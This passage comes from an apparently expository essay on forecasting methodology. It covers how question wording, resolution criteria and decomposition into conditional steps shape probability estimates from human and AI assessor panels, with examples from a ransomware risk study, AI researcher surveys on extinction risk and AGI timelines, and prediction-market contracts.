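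For the ransom, however, comparing the models would have been misleading, because models from two rival developers both took the unintended reading and gave nearly the same first-round medians at the easiest tier, $180,000 and $175,000.

### Rationales and reasoning traces

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model generates before it answers. The traces of all five GPT-5.1 assessors mentioned the inconsistency in the worksheet. The malware analyst, for example, inferred that the average had to include attacks in which nobody paid. Its written rationale also included the multiplication, so a careful reader of that panel's rationales could have found the problem without the traces.

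That would not have worked for the Opus panel. Three of its traces give the baseline as $165,000, but the written rationales mention only reasons such as modest increases and better identification of valuable data. Lorenz and Fritz had a newer model, GPT-5.5, label the reasoning in 1,862 human and AI rationales, and it found no sign of the calculation in any of the Opus rationales. An organiser with only the estimates and rationales would have seen four low numbers with sensible reasons.

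Traces can be incomplete too. The Opus malware analyst started at $175,000 without mentioning any baseline, so the evidence that it used the $165,000 reading comes from that number and its answer to the clarified question. As a simple precaution, the template could require each assessor to state exactly which quantity it is estimating before giving a number.

Human experts' rationales give even less evidence of how they read a question. In the ransomware study, their rationales averaged 234 characters, compared with 414 for Opus and 736 for GPT-5.1, and the experts left 13% of the entries blank. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* mentions one expert whose estimate of one quantity was three times lower than the baseline, and suggests that the expert had ignored the baseline. That may well be right, but a different reading of the question could also have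 produced that estimate.

### What the misreading would do to the risk estimate

Whether $165,000 is the wrong answer depends on how the organisers use it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains two versions of the ransomware calculation that treat payment differently.

In the baseline version, the modellers correctly count non-payment only once. The ransom of $165,000 per successful attack already accounts for it, and they leave the payment rate out of the probability that an attack succeeds.

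In the version with AI assistance, the payment rate and the ransom are separate factors. For the best AI systems of the time, their most likely values were about 34% and $627,000. The published losses suggest the modellers multiplied the two, because the most likely annual loss from ransoms is about 26% of the most likely loss from recovery costs. Multiplying the ransom by the payment rate would give roughly 30%, while leaving out the payment rate would give 89%.

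An answer of $165,000 to this second version would count non-payment twice. At the baseline values, the expected ransom per successful attack should be 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000. The misread figure makes it 0.30 × $165,000, or about $50,000, which is 70% too low.

The error would be much less obvious to a reviewer who looked only at the total. The baseline cost of recovering from an attack is $650,000, so the total loss per attack would fall by 14%, from $815,000 to about $700,000.

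The $550,000 figure also depends on an ambiguous word. The security company Sophos reported an "average" payment of $106,000 for companies of the relevant size. The modellers treated this as a median and, to estimate the mean, multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean ransom demand to the median demand in an earlier Sophos survey. If they had read "average" as the mean, the worksheet would have used $106,000, and every assessor would have started from a much lower baseline whichever way they read the question.

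### The dispute over "best matching"

A question can be clear enough as written and still become ambiguous when someone reports the answers. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the panel's forecasts.

One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel's members would then choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress. The report presented the answers as the probabilities respondents assigned to the scenarios.

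Yarrow, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, criticised this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The argument that followed turned on the difference between these quantities:

- the probability that the world in 2030 will fit a scenario's description;
- the probability that this description will fit better than the other two;
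- the percentage of panelists who will choose it.

Yarrow's own opinion shows how much the first two can differ. She thought there was less than a 0.1% chance that AI would have the abilities in the slow scenario by the end of 2030, which include household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The other two scenarios were more ambitious. So someone with her views should give the slow scenario less than a 0.1% chance of coming true, but be almost certain that it will be the best match of the three. Leaving out the words "best matching" changes the second claim into the first.

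Yarrow also pointed out that a forecast of how panelists will vote is not a probability, and titotal, another writer on the forum, took up this argument. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10% chance that rapid progress will really be the best match. If it is, she expects 70% of the panel to choose it, and if it isn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. She should then predict that (0.10 × 70%) + (0.90 × 10%), or 16%, of the panel will choose rapid progress. Her prediction would equal her own 10% probability if she expected the panel to judge perfectly. Otherwise the two will usually differ, and for an unlikely scenario the predicted vote share will tend to be higher.

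A footnote in the report added to the confusion by saying the question was how likely rapid progress was to be the panelists' most common choice. Someone who is sure that 30% of panelists will choose rapid progress and 70% moderate progress should answer 30% to the question about vote shares and 0% to the footnote's version.

The institute quickly accepted that it should have kept the "best matching" qualification. After titotal joined the discussion, the institute also revised the report and its own forum post to address the problem about votes. A member of the survey team explained that the question was not designed to capture extreme possibilities.

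Yarrow's main complaint, however, was that even the slow scenario was so ambitious that it might have led respondents to expect fast progress. She noted that the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. The comparison is loose because the Metaculus question had stricter conditions, and only a test with other scenarios could show whether the ambitious scenario affected the answers. Describing the question correctly does not address this concern. Yarrow stressed that her criticism applied to one of the 18 questions the report discussed.

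The correction also can't show how the respondents understood the question. Some probably forecast a vote, as they were asked to. Others may have given their own probability for each scenario, which is the more natural thing to ask an expert for, and in that case the published figures mix the two. The respondents' written rationales might reveal such a split, although the Opus panel showed that rationales can leave out the crucial step.

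### Correcting a question after seeing the answers

Lorenz and Fritz could go further than the institute by putting a corrected question to the same panel. But they changed the question after seeing the results, and the new results were closer to the human ones. This is uncomfortably similar to editing a question until it produces the preferred number. Reruns are cheap enough to make this tempting. The ransomware study reportedly cost about $11 to run on GPT-5.1 and $76 on Opus.

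Lorenz and Fritz looked closely at the ransom and at the counts of groups and attacks because the panels disagreed sharply there. They would probably have missed a misreading elsewhere if it happened to produce a plausible number. Correcting only the answers that look wrong inflates a panel's agreement with its benchmark, even if each correction is justified.

The best defence of the rerun is that anyone can work out the intended quantity from the worksheet and the formula, without looking at any panel's estimate. The study asked for the payment rate separately, and the risk model with AI assistance multiplies it by the ransom. That calculation only makes sense if the ransom is the amount paid by those who pay.

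This is a good argument, but the documents don't all support it. The question asked for the mean over all successful attacks, and the baseline calculation uses that mean. The eight assessors that started from $165,000 arguably followed their instructions better than the human experts did.

The organisers can adopt either reading without changing the baseline, provided the formula matches it. They can define the ransom as the amount paid by those who pay and multiply it by 30%, or define it as the mean over all attacks and remove the payment rate from the formula. Both give an expected ransom of $165,000, so an organiser could not use this correction to raise or lower the baseline risk. At the higher tiers, the results could differ if an assessor's stated payment rate did not match the one implied by its ransom estimates.

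The similarity between the new answers and the human experts' answers is weaker support. It suggests that both groups were now estimating the same quantity, but if the experts were the ones who misread the question, matching them would have made the risk estimate worse.

Many risk questions have no formula that could settle what they mean. Suppose someone writes a question about "an AI catastrophe", sees the pooled estimate, and then explains that the question was only ever about extinction. The explanation may be sincere, but unless the question writer recorded the intended meaning beforehand, readers cannot tell whether the question has been clarified or changed.

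## Choosing the resolution criteria

One assessor gives "AI catastrophe" a 3% chance and another gives it 15%. They may still hold the same views about AI, if the first counts only human extinction by 2100 and the second also counts any permanent loss of human control, however late it comes. Different resolution criteria define different events, so different estimates can all be correct. But when someone reports the estimates under a single label, such as "AI catastrophe" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do), readers mistake differences in what was estimated for differences of opinion.

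The author of a question has to decide:

- how severe the outcome must be;
- by what date it must happen;
- what must have caused it;
- what the assessors should take for granted;
- which source or judge will settle the answer.

### Which estimates must come in order

If every future in which A happens is also one in which B happens, A cannot be more likely than B. This rule, logical inclusion, is the simplest check on a set of related questions. Take three invented ones: whether humans will be extinct by 2100, whether they will be extinct or permanently disempowered by 2100, and whether they will ever be either. Suppose an assessor divides up the possible futures like this:

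| Future | Probability | Extinct by 2100? | Extinct or disempowered by 2100? | Ever extinct or disempowered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | yes | yes | yes |
| Permanent disempowerment by 2100, but no extinction by then | 4% | no | yes | yes |
| Either one, but only after 2100 | 8% | no | no | yes |
| Neither, ever | 85% | no | no | no |

Adding up the rows marked "yes" gives answers of 3%, 7% and 15%. If the assessor had answered 6%, 5% and 12%, the first two could not both be right, but the check doesn't show which one is wrong.

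The check also works on pooled estimates if the same assessors answer every question. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds cannot fall when every individual answer rises or stays the same. So if the pooled estimates are in the wrong order, at least one assessor's answers are too.

Market prices sometimes fail this test. On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a rough probability. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) describe a set of contracts on rainfall in Dallas in January 2026. The prices implied that more than 3 inches of rain was more likely than more than 2. Google's Gemini 3 identified the contradiction, relied on weather reports instead, and gave more than 2 inches a 22% chance when the market price was 98 cents. The total stayed below 2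 inches. The contradiction showed only that some price was wrong, and Gemini needed the weather reports to work out which. This success was hand-picked, and models in the study were usually wrong when they disagreed with the market by that much.

### How severity and deadlines change a disagreement

The median AI specialist in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline. One person could hold both views, so the two figures aren't evidence that the groups disagree.

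A deadline can also make people seem to disagree about danger when they disagree only about timing. Suppose two assessors both think that AI far more capable than people will arrive eventually, and that it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. One gives a 90% chance that it will arrive early enough to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the other gives 10%. Their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 are then 18% and 2%, but without the deadline both would say 20%. If the deadline were next year, both estimates would be close to zero.

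The severity threshold can do the same. Suppose two people each see a 10% chance that humans permanently lose control of their future. If one expects extinction to follow in nine out of ten of those cases and the other in one out of ten, they will put the chance of extinction at 9% and 1%. An organiser would report a ninefold disagreement about AI risk after asking only about extinction, but no disagreement after asking only about permanent loss of control.

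### Three versions of one extinction question

The 2023 survey of AI researchers randomly gave each participant one of the three extinction questions described earlier. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so comparing their answers gives better evidence of how the question affects the answer than comparing separate surveys does.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
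|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The mean was 1.8 points lower with the deadline. Based on the published standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, so it could easily be chance. The share of researchers who gave 10% or more was about 6 points lower, or 2.5 standard errors, which is less likely to be chance. The deadline probably lowered the answers a little, as it should.

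The deadline lowered the estimates surprisingly little. Taken at face value, the two means imply that 89% of the risk falls within the next century. Researchers may believe that, or many of those who saw no deadline may have assumed one, because few people asked about the future of AI think thousands of years ahead. In that case, the two groups were answering nearly the same question, and the 5% is not really an estimate for all time.

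The difference between two means combines the effect of changing the event with the effect of changing the wording. Requiring loss of control as the cause narrows the event, so it cannot raise a coherent estimate, yet the mean rose by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. If the researchers understood the questions as written, the wording must have raised the mean by at least 3.2 points, and by more if the narrower event lowered it. The 2022 edition also found a higher mean for the narrower event, in much smaller groups, with 20.5% from 162 people compared with 15.7% from 149 for the broader one.

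In a fourth question, all participants were asked to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2,704 researchers who answered gave the worst outcome a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

The 9% mean looks too low, since all three extinction questions had higher means. "Extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and assuming that such machines will exist should raise the probability if a catastrophe requires them. Different respondents can't be the main explanation, because the people who answered the extinction questions also received this one. Some may have expected weaker AI to cause the catastrophe, or classed disempowerment as "on balance bad". Dividing 100% among five options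 may also have left less for the worst one. Someone looking for "the average AI researcher's estimate of catastrophe" could truthfully report either 9% or 19% from this survey.

### When machines can do everything

The survey also collected forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, using two definitions. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. Under both definitions, respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Separate random groups answered the two questions, with 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations.

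An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. On that reading, full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecasts put it 69 years later:

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

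The gap appeared in the survey's first edition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported that edition, called the two questions "logically similar".

Random assignment shows that the gap came from differences between the two sets of questions, but the sets differed in more than their definitions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption could have made the forecast date earlier, though probably not by 69 years. If researchers saw a 20% chance of a disruption that would rule out the milestone before 2047, dropping the assumption would lower the probability of reaching it by then from 50% to 40%. The forecast for occupations was only 10% by 2037 and did not reach 50% until 2116.

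The preceding questions may matter more. The group asked about occupations first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last automated and predicted a date for it. After giving a late date for the hardest job they could think of, they could hardly give an earlier one for all jobs. The other group did no similar exercise for tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* leaves the gap unexplained. The preprint also suggests that people may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may have thought about adoption despite the instructions.

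A second experiment in the survey kept the event fixed and changed the question format. Half the participants received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received numbers of years (10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence) and gave a probability for each. Answers in both formats are points on the same curve, so coherent answers should not depend on the format. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% after 17 years (roughly 2040) for people who had received probabilities and after 34 years (roughly 2057) for people who had received numbers of years.

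The published date of 2047 combines the two formats. A survey that used only one of them would have reported either 2040 or 2057. This 17-year difference due to wording is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. Both editions used both formats, so the format doesn't explain that movement.

Some edits make no visible difference. When 1,329 researchers were asked how much priority AI safety research deserves, half of them saw a definition with an extra example, about finding and reducing bias in AI. The two halves gave similar answers.

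Whether a forecast has moved earlier or later can depend on the milestone. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition of the survey under a headline that ends "sooner than we thought". Readers can check such a claim only if they know which milestone and which earlier edition it refers to.

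### Comparing AGI dates from different crowds

Published dates for AGI are hard to compare because they usually come from different people using different definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists several alongside its own results. The median Metaculus forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave 2043. Forecasts from explicit models ranged from 2052, for one that compares AI training with the computation done by living things, to after the year 3000.

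The Metaculus forecast of 2031 for AGI is 16 years earlier than the researchers' 2047, but half of that gap comes from comparing forecasts made in different years. The researchers answered in October 2023, and the Metaculus forecast from that year was 2039. The remaining eight years could reflect who was asked, the definition used or the answer format. Within the researchers' survey alone, changing the answer format shifted the estimate by 17 years, and asking about occupations rather than tasks shifted it by 69 years.

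*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports an April and May 2026 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, includes timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario. That scenario and high-level machine intelligence are different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable, even if a headline calls both AGI. Two crowds need the same definition before we can tell whether they disagree. We can measure the effect of the choice of definition by giving one crowd both definitions, which is easy with a fixed panel of AI assessors.

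### Conditions built into the question

A question can also tell assessors what to assume. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a March 2026 talk at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survey took the no-deadline extinction question from the AI researchers' survey and added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

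Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. Both are far above the AI researchers' figures, but Kestin and Soares warn against a direct comparison. People had chosen to attend an event about AI causing extinction, they picked from seven ranges instead of writing a number, more than two years had passed, and the added assumption may have pushed answers up.

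The assumption turns the question into one about a conditional probability. Write E for extinction or disempowerment and U for unimpeded development. Then

$$P(E) = P(U)\,P(E \mid U) + P(\text{not } U)\,P(E \mid \text{not } U)$$

Suppose someone gives E a 50% chance if development is unimpeded and 10% if it isn't, and thinks unimpeded development is 60% likely. Their overall probability of E is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. Their probability that development is unimpeded *and* E follows is 0.6 × 50%, or 30%. The 50%, 34% and 30% figures all describe the same beliefs, and a careless report could call any of them "the risk of AI catastrophe".

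To be consistent, the 30% must be no higher than the 34%, because adding "and companies proceed unimpeded" narrows the event and so can never raise its probability. That limit doesn't apply to the 50%, since "assuming that companies proceed unimpeded" discards the futures in which they don't, which can move the probability either way.

The formula also limits how much of the gap between the Harvard audience and the researchers the assumption could explain. Someone who gives E a 50% chance under the assumption and 5% without it must think unimpeded development is at most 10% likely. That is possible, but the audience's self-selection seems more likely to explain most of the gap. Kestin and Soares used the same question before and after the talk, so their data cannot isolate the effect of the added sentence. They could have isolated it by giving half the audience the original question.

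### The source or judge that decides

A question with an exact deadline can still omit information needed to resolve it. Gu and colleagues, who let Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days, excluded a contract on the "top AI model" of the month. It would pay out if a particular version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was "the top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 30 April 2026. The rule did not specify which ranking to use, and well-known leaderboards can disagree on any given day.

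Traders therefore had to predict which leaderboard Kalshi would use. Suppose an assessor thinks the model has a 90% chance of leading one ranking and a 20% chance of leading another, and that Kalshi is equally likely to use either. The right answer is 55%, which is a poor estimate for either ranking. Later versions of the contract fixed this by naming the LMArena leaderboard.

A source may change, so naming it is not always enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

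The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models could score lower on a harder set. The institute says the question will still resolve at 33% or more. A rule that counted only the newest problems at the deadline could produce a lower figure for the same progress. The experts underestimated the models, but the size of their error depends partly on which problems count.

Small print can reverse the correct answer. One Kalshi contract would resolve "yes" if the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve held more than 415 million barrels on 1 April 2026. The reserve had held 415.44 million for weeks, and the government had just announced that it would release 172 million, so a fall looked nearly certain. But the official report gives the level at 7 a.m. on Fridays, and the government had awarded the first contracts for the release only on the last Friday before the deadline. Gemini 3 noticed this,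 switched sides and bought "yes" at 12 cents. The report gave 415.44 million barrels, and the price rose to 87 cents.

Another contract was on whether the US president would sign any executive order between 19 and 25 April. Gemini 3 first put the chance at about 77%, close to the market price, then cut it to 31% after finding that the order in the news dated from 18 April, one day too early to count. The president signed no executive orders that week.

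Together these two contracts brought in about $65 of the trial's $161 gain, although the model traded in 129 markets. They show that an assessor can understand the world correctly and still get the answer wrong by overlooking a cut-off. Gu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often careful reading of the rules is profitable.

### Precise questions about the wrong outcome

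The oil contract specified an exact threshold, date and source, and it correctly resolved "yes". But it would have misled anyone who used it to find out whether the government was about to draw down the reserve.

This problem is harder for questions about AI catastrophe. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if they lose control of their future, nobody can confirm by a given date that the loss is permanent. A question writer might replace both with a question that can be settled, such as whether "an AI system causes events that kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100, according to a named international body". This is far more precise, but it leaves out a future in which AI systems gradually take over every important decision and nobody dies.

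A substitute event that contains the feared outcome gives an upper limit on that outcome's probability, and one that lies inside it gives a lower limit. A substitute that only partly overlaps with the outcome may give neither. If AI killed everyone by 2100, the deaths required by the substitute event would have occurred, although the international body would not have survived to report them. So if an assessor gives 2% for the deaths themselves, its probability for that kind of extinction can be no higher than 2%. The same answer puts no limit on its probability for permanent disempowerment, which could be 1% or 20%.

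Precise criteria are useful even for a question that nobody will ever score, because they help the assessors estimate the same event. Defining "disempowerment" with a few examples of what counts would help without reducing it to a death toll. Some borderline cases might be impossible to resolve, but the assessors would be estimating the outcome that prompted the question. The 2% from the death-toll question should be reported as the probability of that death toll, because calling it the probability of "AI catastrophe" would treat a loss of control without deaths as impossible.

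## Splitting an event into conditional steps

Once the resolution criteria define the event, the question writer can ask the assessors either for its probability directly or for the probability of each step given the earlier ones. In the second case, the answers are multiplied to get the probability of the event.

The multiplication relies on the chain rule. For three steps A, B and C,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

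Suppose criminals attack 1,000 hospitals. They break into 400 of the networks, spread through 240 of those, and encrypt the files in 180 of those. The step probabilities are 40%, 60% and 75%, and their product is 18%, which matches the 180 encrypted hospitals out of 1,000. The steps need not be independent, because the 60% is a share of the 400 hospitals with a break-in and the 75% is a share of the 240 where the attackers spread.

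A coherent assessor therefore gives 18% whether it estimates the event directly or multiplies the steps. If an assessor answers 18% directly but its steps multiply to 9%, and chance variation between runs can't explain the gap, then the steps, the direct answer or both are wrong.

### Shading probabilities toward the middle

An assessor may avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. This adds little error to a single estimate, but the errors compound when the estimates for the conditional steps are multiplied together.

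If an event requires six steps, each with a true conditional probability of 95%, its probability is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. An assessor who cautiously reports 85% for each step gets 37.7%. If the six steps are instead safeguards, and a disaster happens unless all six hold, the same cautious answers raise the estimated risk of disaster from 26.5% to 62.3%.

| What the six items are | Risk at 95% each | Risk at 85% each |
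|---|---|---|
| Steps that must all happen for a disaster | 73.5% | 37.7% |
| Safeguards that must all hold to prevent one | 26.5% | 62.3% |

In both rows, the shading lowers the probability that all six items come true, which is the risk in the first row and the chance of safety in the second. So an author who knew that a panel shaded its answers could lower the risk estimate by splitting the path to disaster into steps, or raise it by splitting the path to safety.

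The bias would matter much less if the assessor answered the direct question. Moving from 95% to 85% shrinks the log-odds by about 41%. If the assessor shrinks the log-odds of a direct answer by the same proportion, 73.5% becomes about 65%, an error of 9 percentage points, compared with 36 for the six-step version.

Shading has the opposite effect on unlikely steps. Three steps at 5% each multiply to 0.0125%, but if the assessor reports 15% for each, the product is 27 times as high. Splitting an event can therefore lower or raise a biased assessor's estimate, depending on whether the steps are mostly likely or mostly unlikely.

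### Failing to update on the earlier steps

The chain rule requires each step's probability to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time at the half of hospitals with weak defences and 30% of the time at the half with strong defences. Across all hospitals, each step has a 60% chance of success. But a hospital where the first step succeeded is more likely to have weak defences, so the second step should get a higher probability, and the third a higher one still.

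| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on earlier steps | 60% | 75% | 84% | 37.8% |
| Not updating | 60% | 60% | 60% | 21.6% |

An assessor can also overestimate the chance of a successful attack, for example by ignoring that a noisy break-in could alert the hospital's security staff and make the later steps harder.

The cyber-risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* use the chain rule to calculate how likely an attack is to succeed. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. In principle, experts should estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier ones succeeded. To keep the task manageable, the modellers asked them to assume only that the step immediately before had succeeded.

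Their justification is that a failure at any step ends the attack. This works if experts take the success of one step to imply the success of every step before it. In the hospital example, an expert who reasons that way gives the third step 84%, while one who considers only the second step's success gives it 75%, which lowers the product from 37.8% to 33.8%. In this case, the shortcut makes most of the correction but not all of it.

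According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the dependencies between parameters is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 among five parameters to 45 among ten.

### Treating an optional step as necessary

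Even perfect conditional probabilities give the wrong answer if the event can happen without one of the steps. Suppose that attackers have a 50% chance of stealing an administrator's password, that the attack succeeds 60% of the time if they get it, and that it succeeds 20% of the time by other means if they don't. The overall chance of success is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 40\%$$

A chain that lists the password as a required step contains only the first term and gives 30%. Unlike shading, this error always lowers the estimate of the event being split. More careful answers from the assessors cannot fix it, because the mistake is in the list of steps.

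*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the cyber-risk models, gives rules for avoiding such mistakes. Modellers should leave out steps that help an attack but aren't necessary. They should also leave out steps whose ways of failing are already covered by an earlier step, since counting the same obstacle twice makes the product too low. In some scenarios, the cyber-risk models set the success rate for the tactic of evading defences to 100%, because the success rates of other steps already reflect how well the attacker hides.

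These rules don't remove the problem entirely. Murray and colleagues could have included a "leak" term in their formulas to cover routes to success that the model leaves out, but they set it to zero for simplicity. Shading, failing to update and overlooking other routes are the main parts of what critics of multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe call the multiple stage fallacy.

### Errors in the direct answer

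Asking directly about the whole event can also produce errors, because people tend to overestimate the probability that several things will all happen. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, let people bet either on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most people preferred the seven draws, although their probability is 0.9⁷, or 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw.

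Most people also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. That bet had a 52% chance of winning. The usual explanation is that people start from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it far enough. The preferences show the direction of the error but not its size, because the bets' probabilities were within a few points of each other.

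In more realistic questions, adding a step can make the whole event seem more likely. This is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

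In another experiment, closer to risk forecasting, they asked 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, though the two together can't be more likely than the suspension. The invasion presumably gave forecasters a reason for the suspension that they hadn't thought of themselves.

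A direct question that describes a detailed path to catastrophe may produce an estimate that is too high, while splitting the same path into likely steps may produce one that is too low. So when splitting lowers a panel's estimate, it may have corrected the first error or introduced the second. Multiplying gives the right answer in Bar-Hillel's experiment because the experimenter supplied the exact probability of each draw, but nobody can supply exact probabilities for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

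### Does splitting make people more accurate?

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated unfamiliar quantities directly, and the other estimated components that the researchers then combined. The combined estimates were more accurate, and splitting helped most on problems the participants knew little about.

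This is encouraging, but the participants were estimating quantities, such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in a year. A direct guess at such a number can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so even rough estimates of its components can improve it. A probability cannot exceed 100%, and a direct estimate of 30% has much less room for improvement than a guess about film.

Splitting was less helpful in *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), which compared probability distributions that people gave directly for unknown quantities with distributions calculated from components. Splitting improved neither accuracy nor calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often people turn out to be right. Together the two studies suggest that splitting helps with some unfamiliar quantities but doesn't reliably make people better at judging their own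 uncertainty.

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) analyzed mathematically how random errors carry over when someone divides the world into background conditions, estimates the event's probability under each, and takes a weighted average. For example, an assessor might estimate the chance of a successful attack on hospitals with four different levels of security. Their analysis shows that decomposing an estimate this way can reduce random error, provided that people can judge the components with reasonable precision.

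That result doesn't carry over to a chain of steps, because proportional errors accumulate when the estimates are multiplied. If the four levels of security are equally common and each estimate has an independent random error of about 8 percentage points, some of the errors cancel and the average has an error of about 4 points. With six steps and an independent random error of about 10% of each step's value, the product is typically off by about 24%. If all six estimates are 10% too low, the product is 47% too low.

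### Subquestions that inform a forecast

A language model can answer subquestions and then use its answers as background when it estimates the probability of the original event, without multiplying them together. An overly cautious answer to a subquestion then has no fixed effect on the final estimate, because the model can give it little weight.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition on 500 questions about events in late 2025. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each question, and OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then forecast each original question twice, with and without this material.

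Bosse and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts with subquestions did better 94.4% of the time. They call the improvement significant, but 94.4% is slightly below the usual 95% standard.

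The gain came entirely from better calibration. The calibration part of the error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The subquestions may have improved calibration by reducing Gemini's bias toward yes. Across the full set of 1,499 questions, every model's average forecast was at least 37%, although only about 29% of the events happened.

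The improvement may have come from the extra research behind the forecasts with subquestions rather than from the splitting itself. GPT-5 did that research two days after the main research, so it might also have found newer information. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary forecasts the same amount of extra research on the same day.

Simply telling a model to split the problem seems to help less. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 questions and four models from 2024. One prompt asked for a Fermi estimate, which builds an answer from rough guesses about its components, and another asked the model to decompose the event. These two prompts had Brier scores 0.008 and 0.007 worse than the plain request, respectively, and neither difference was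 statistically significant.

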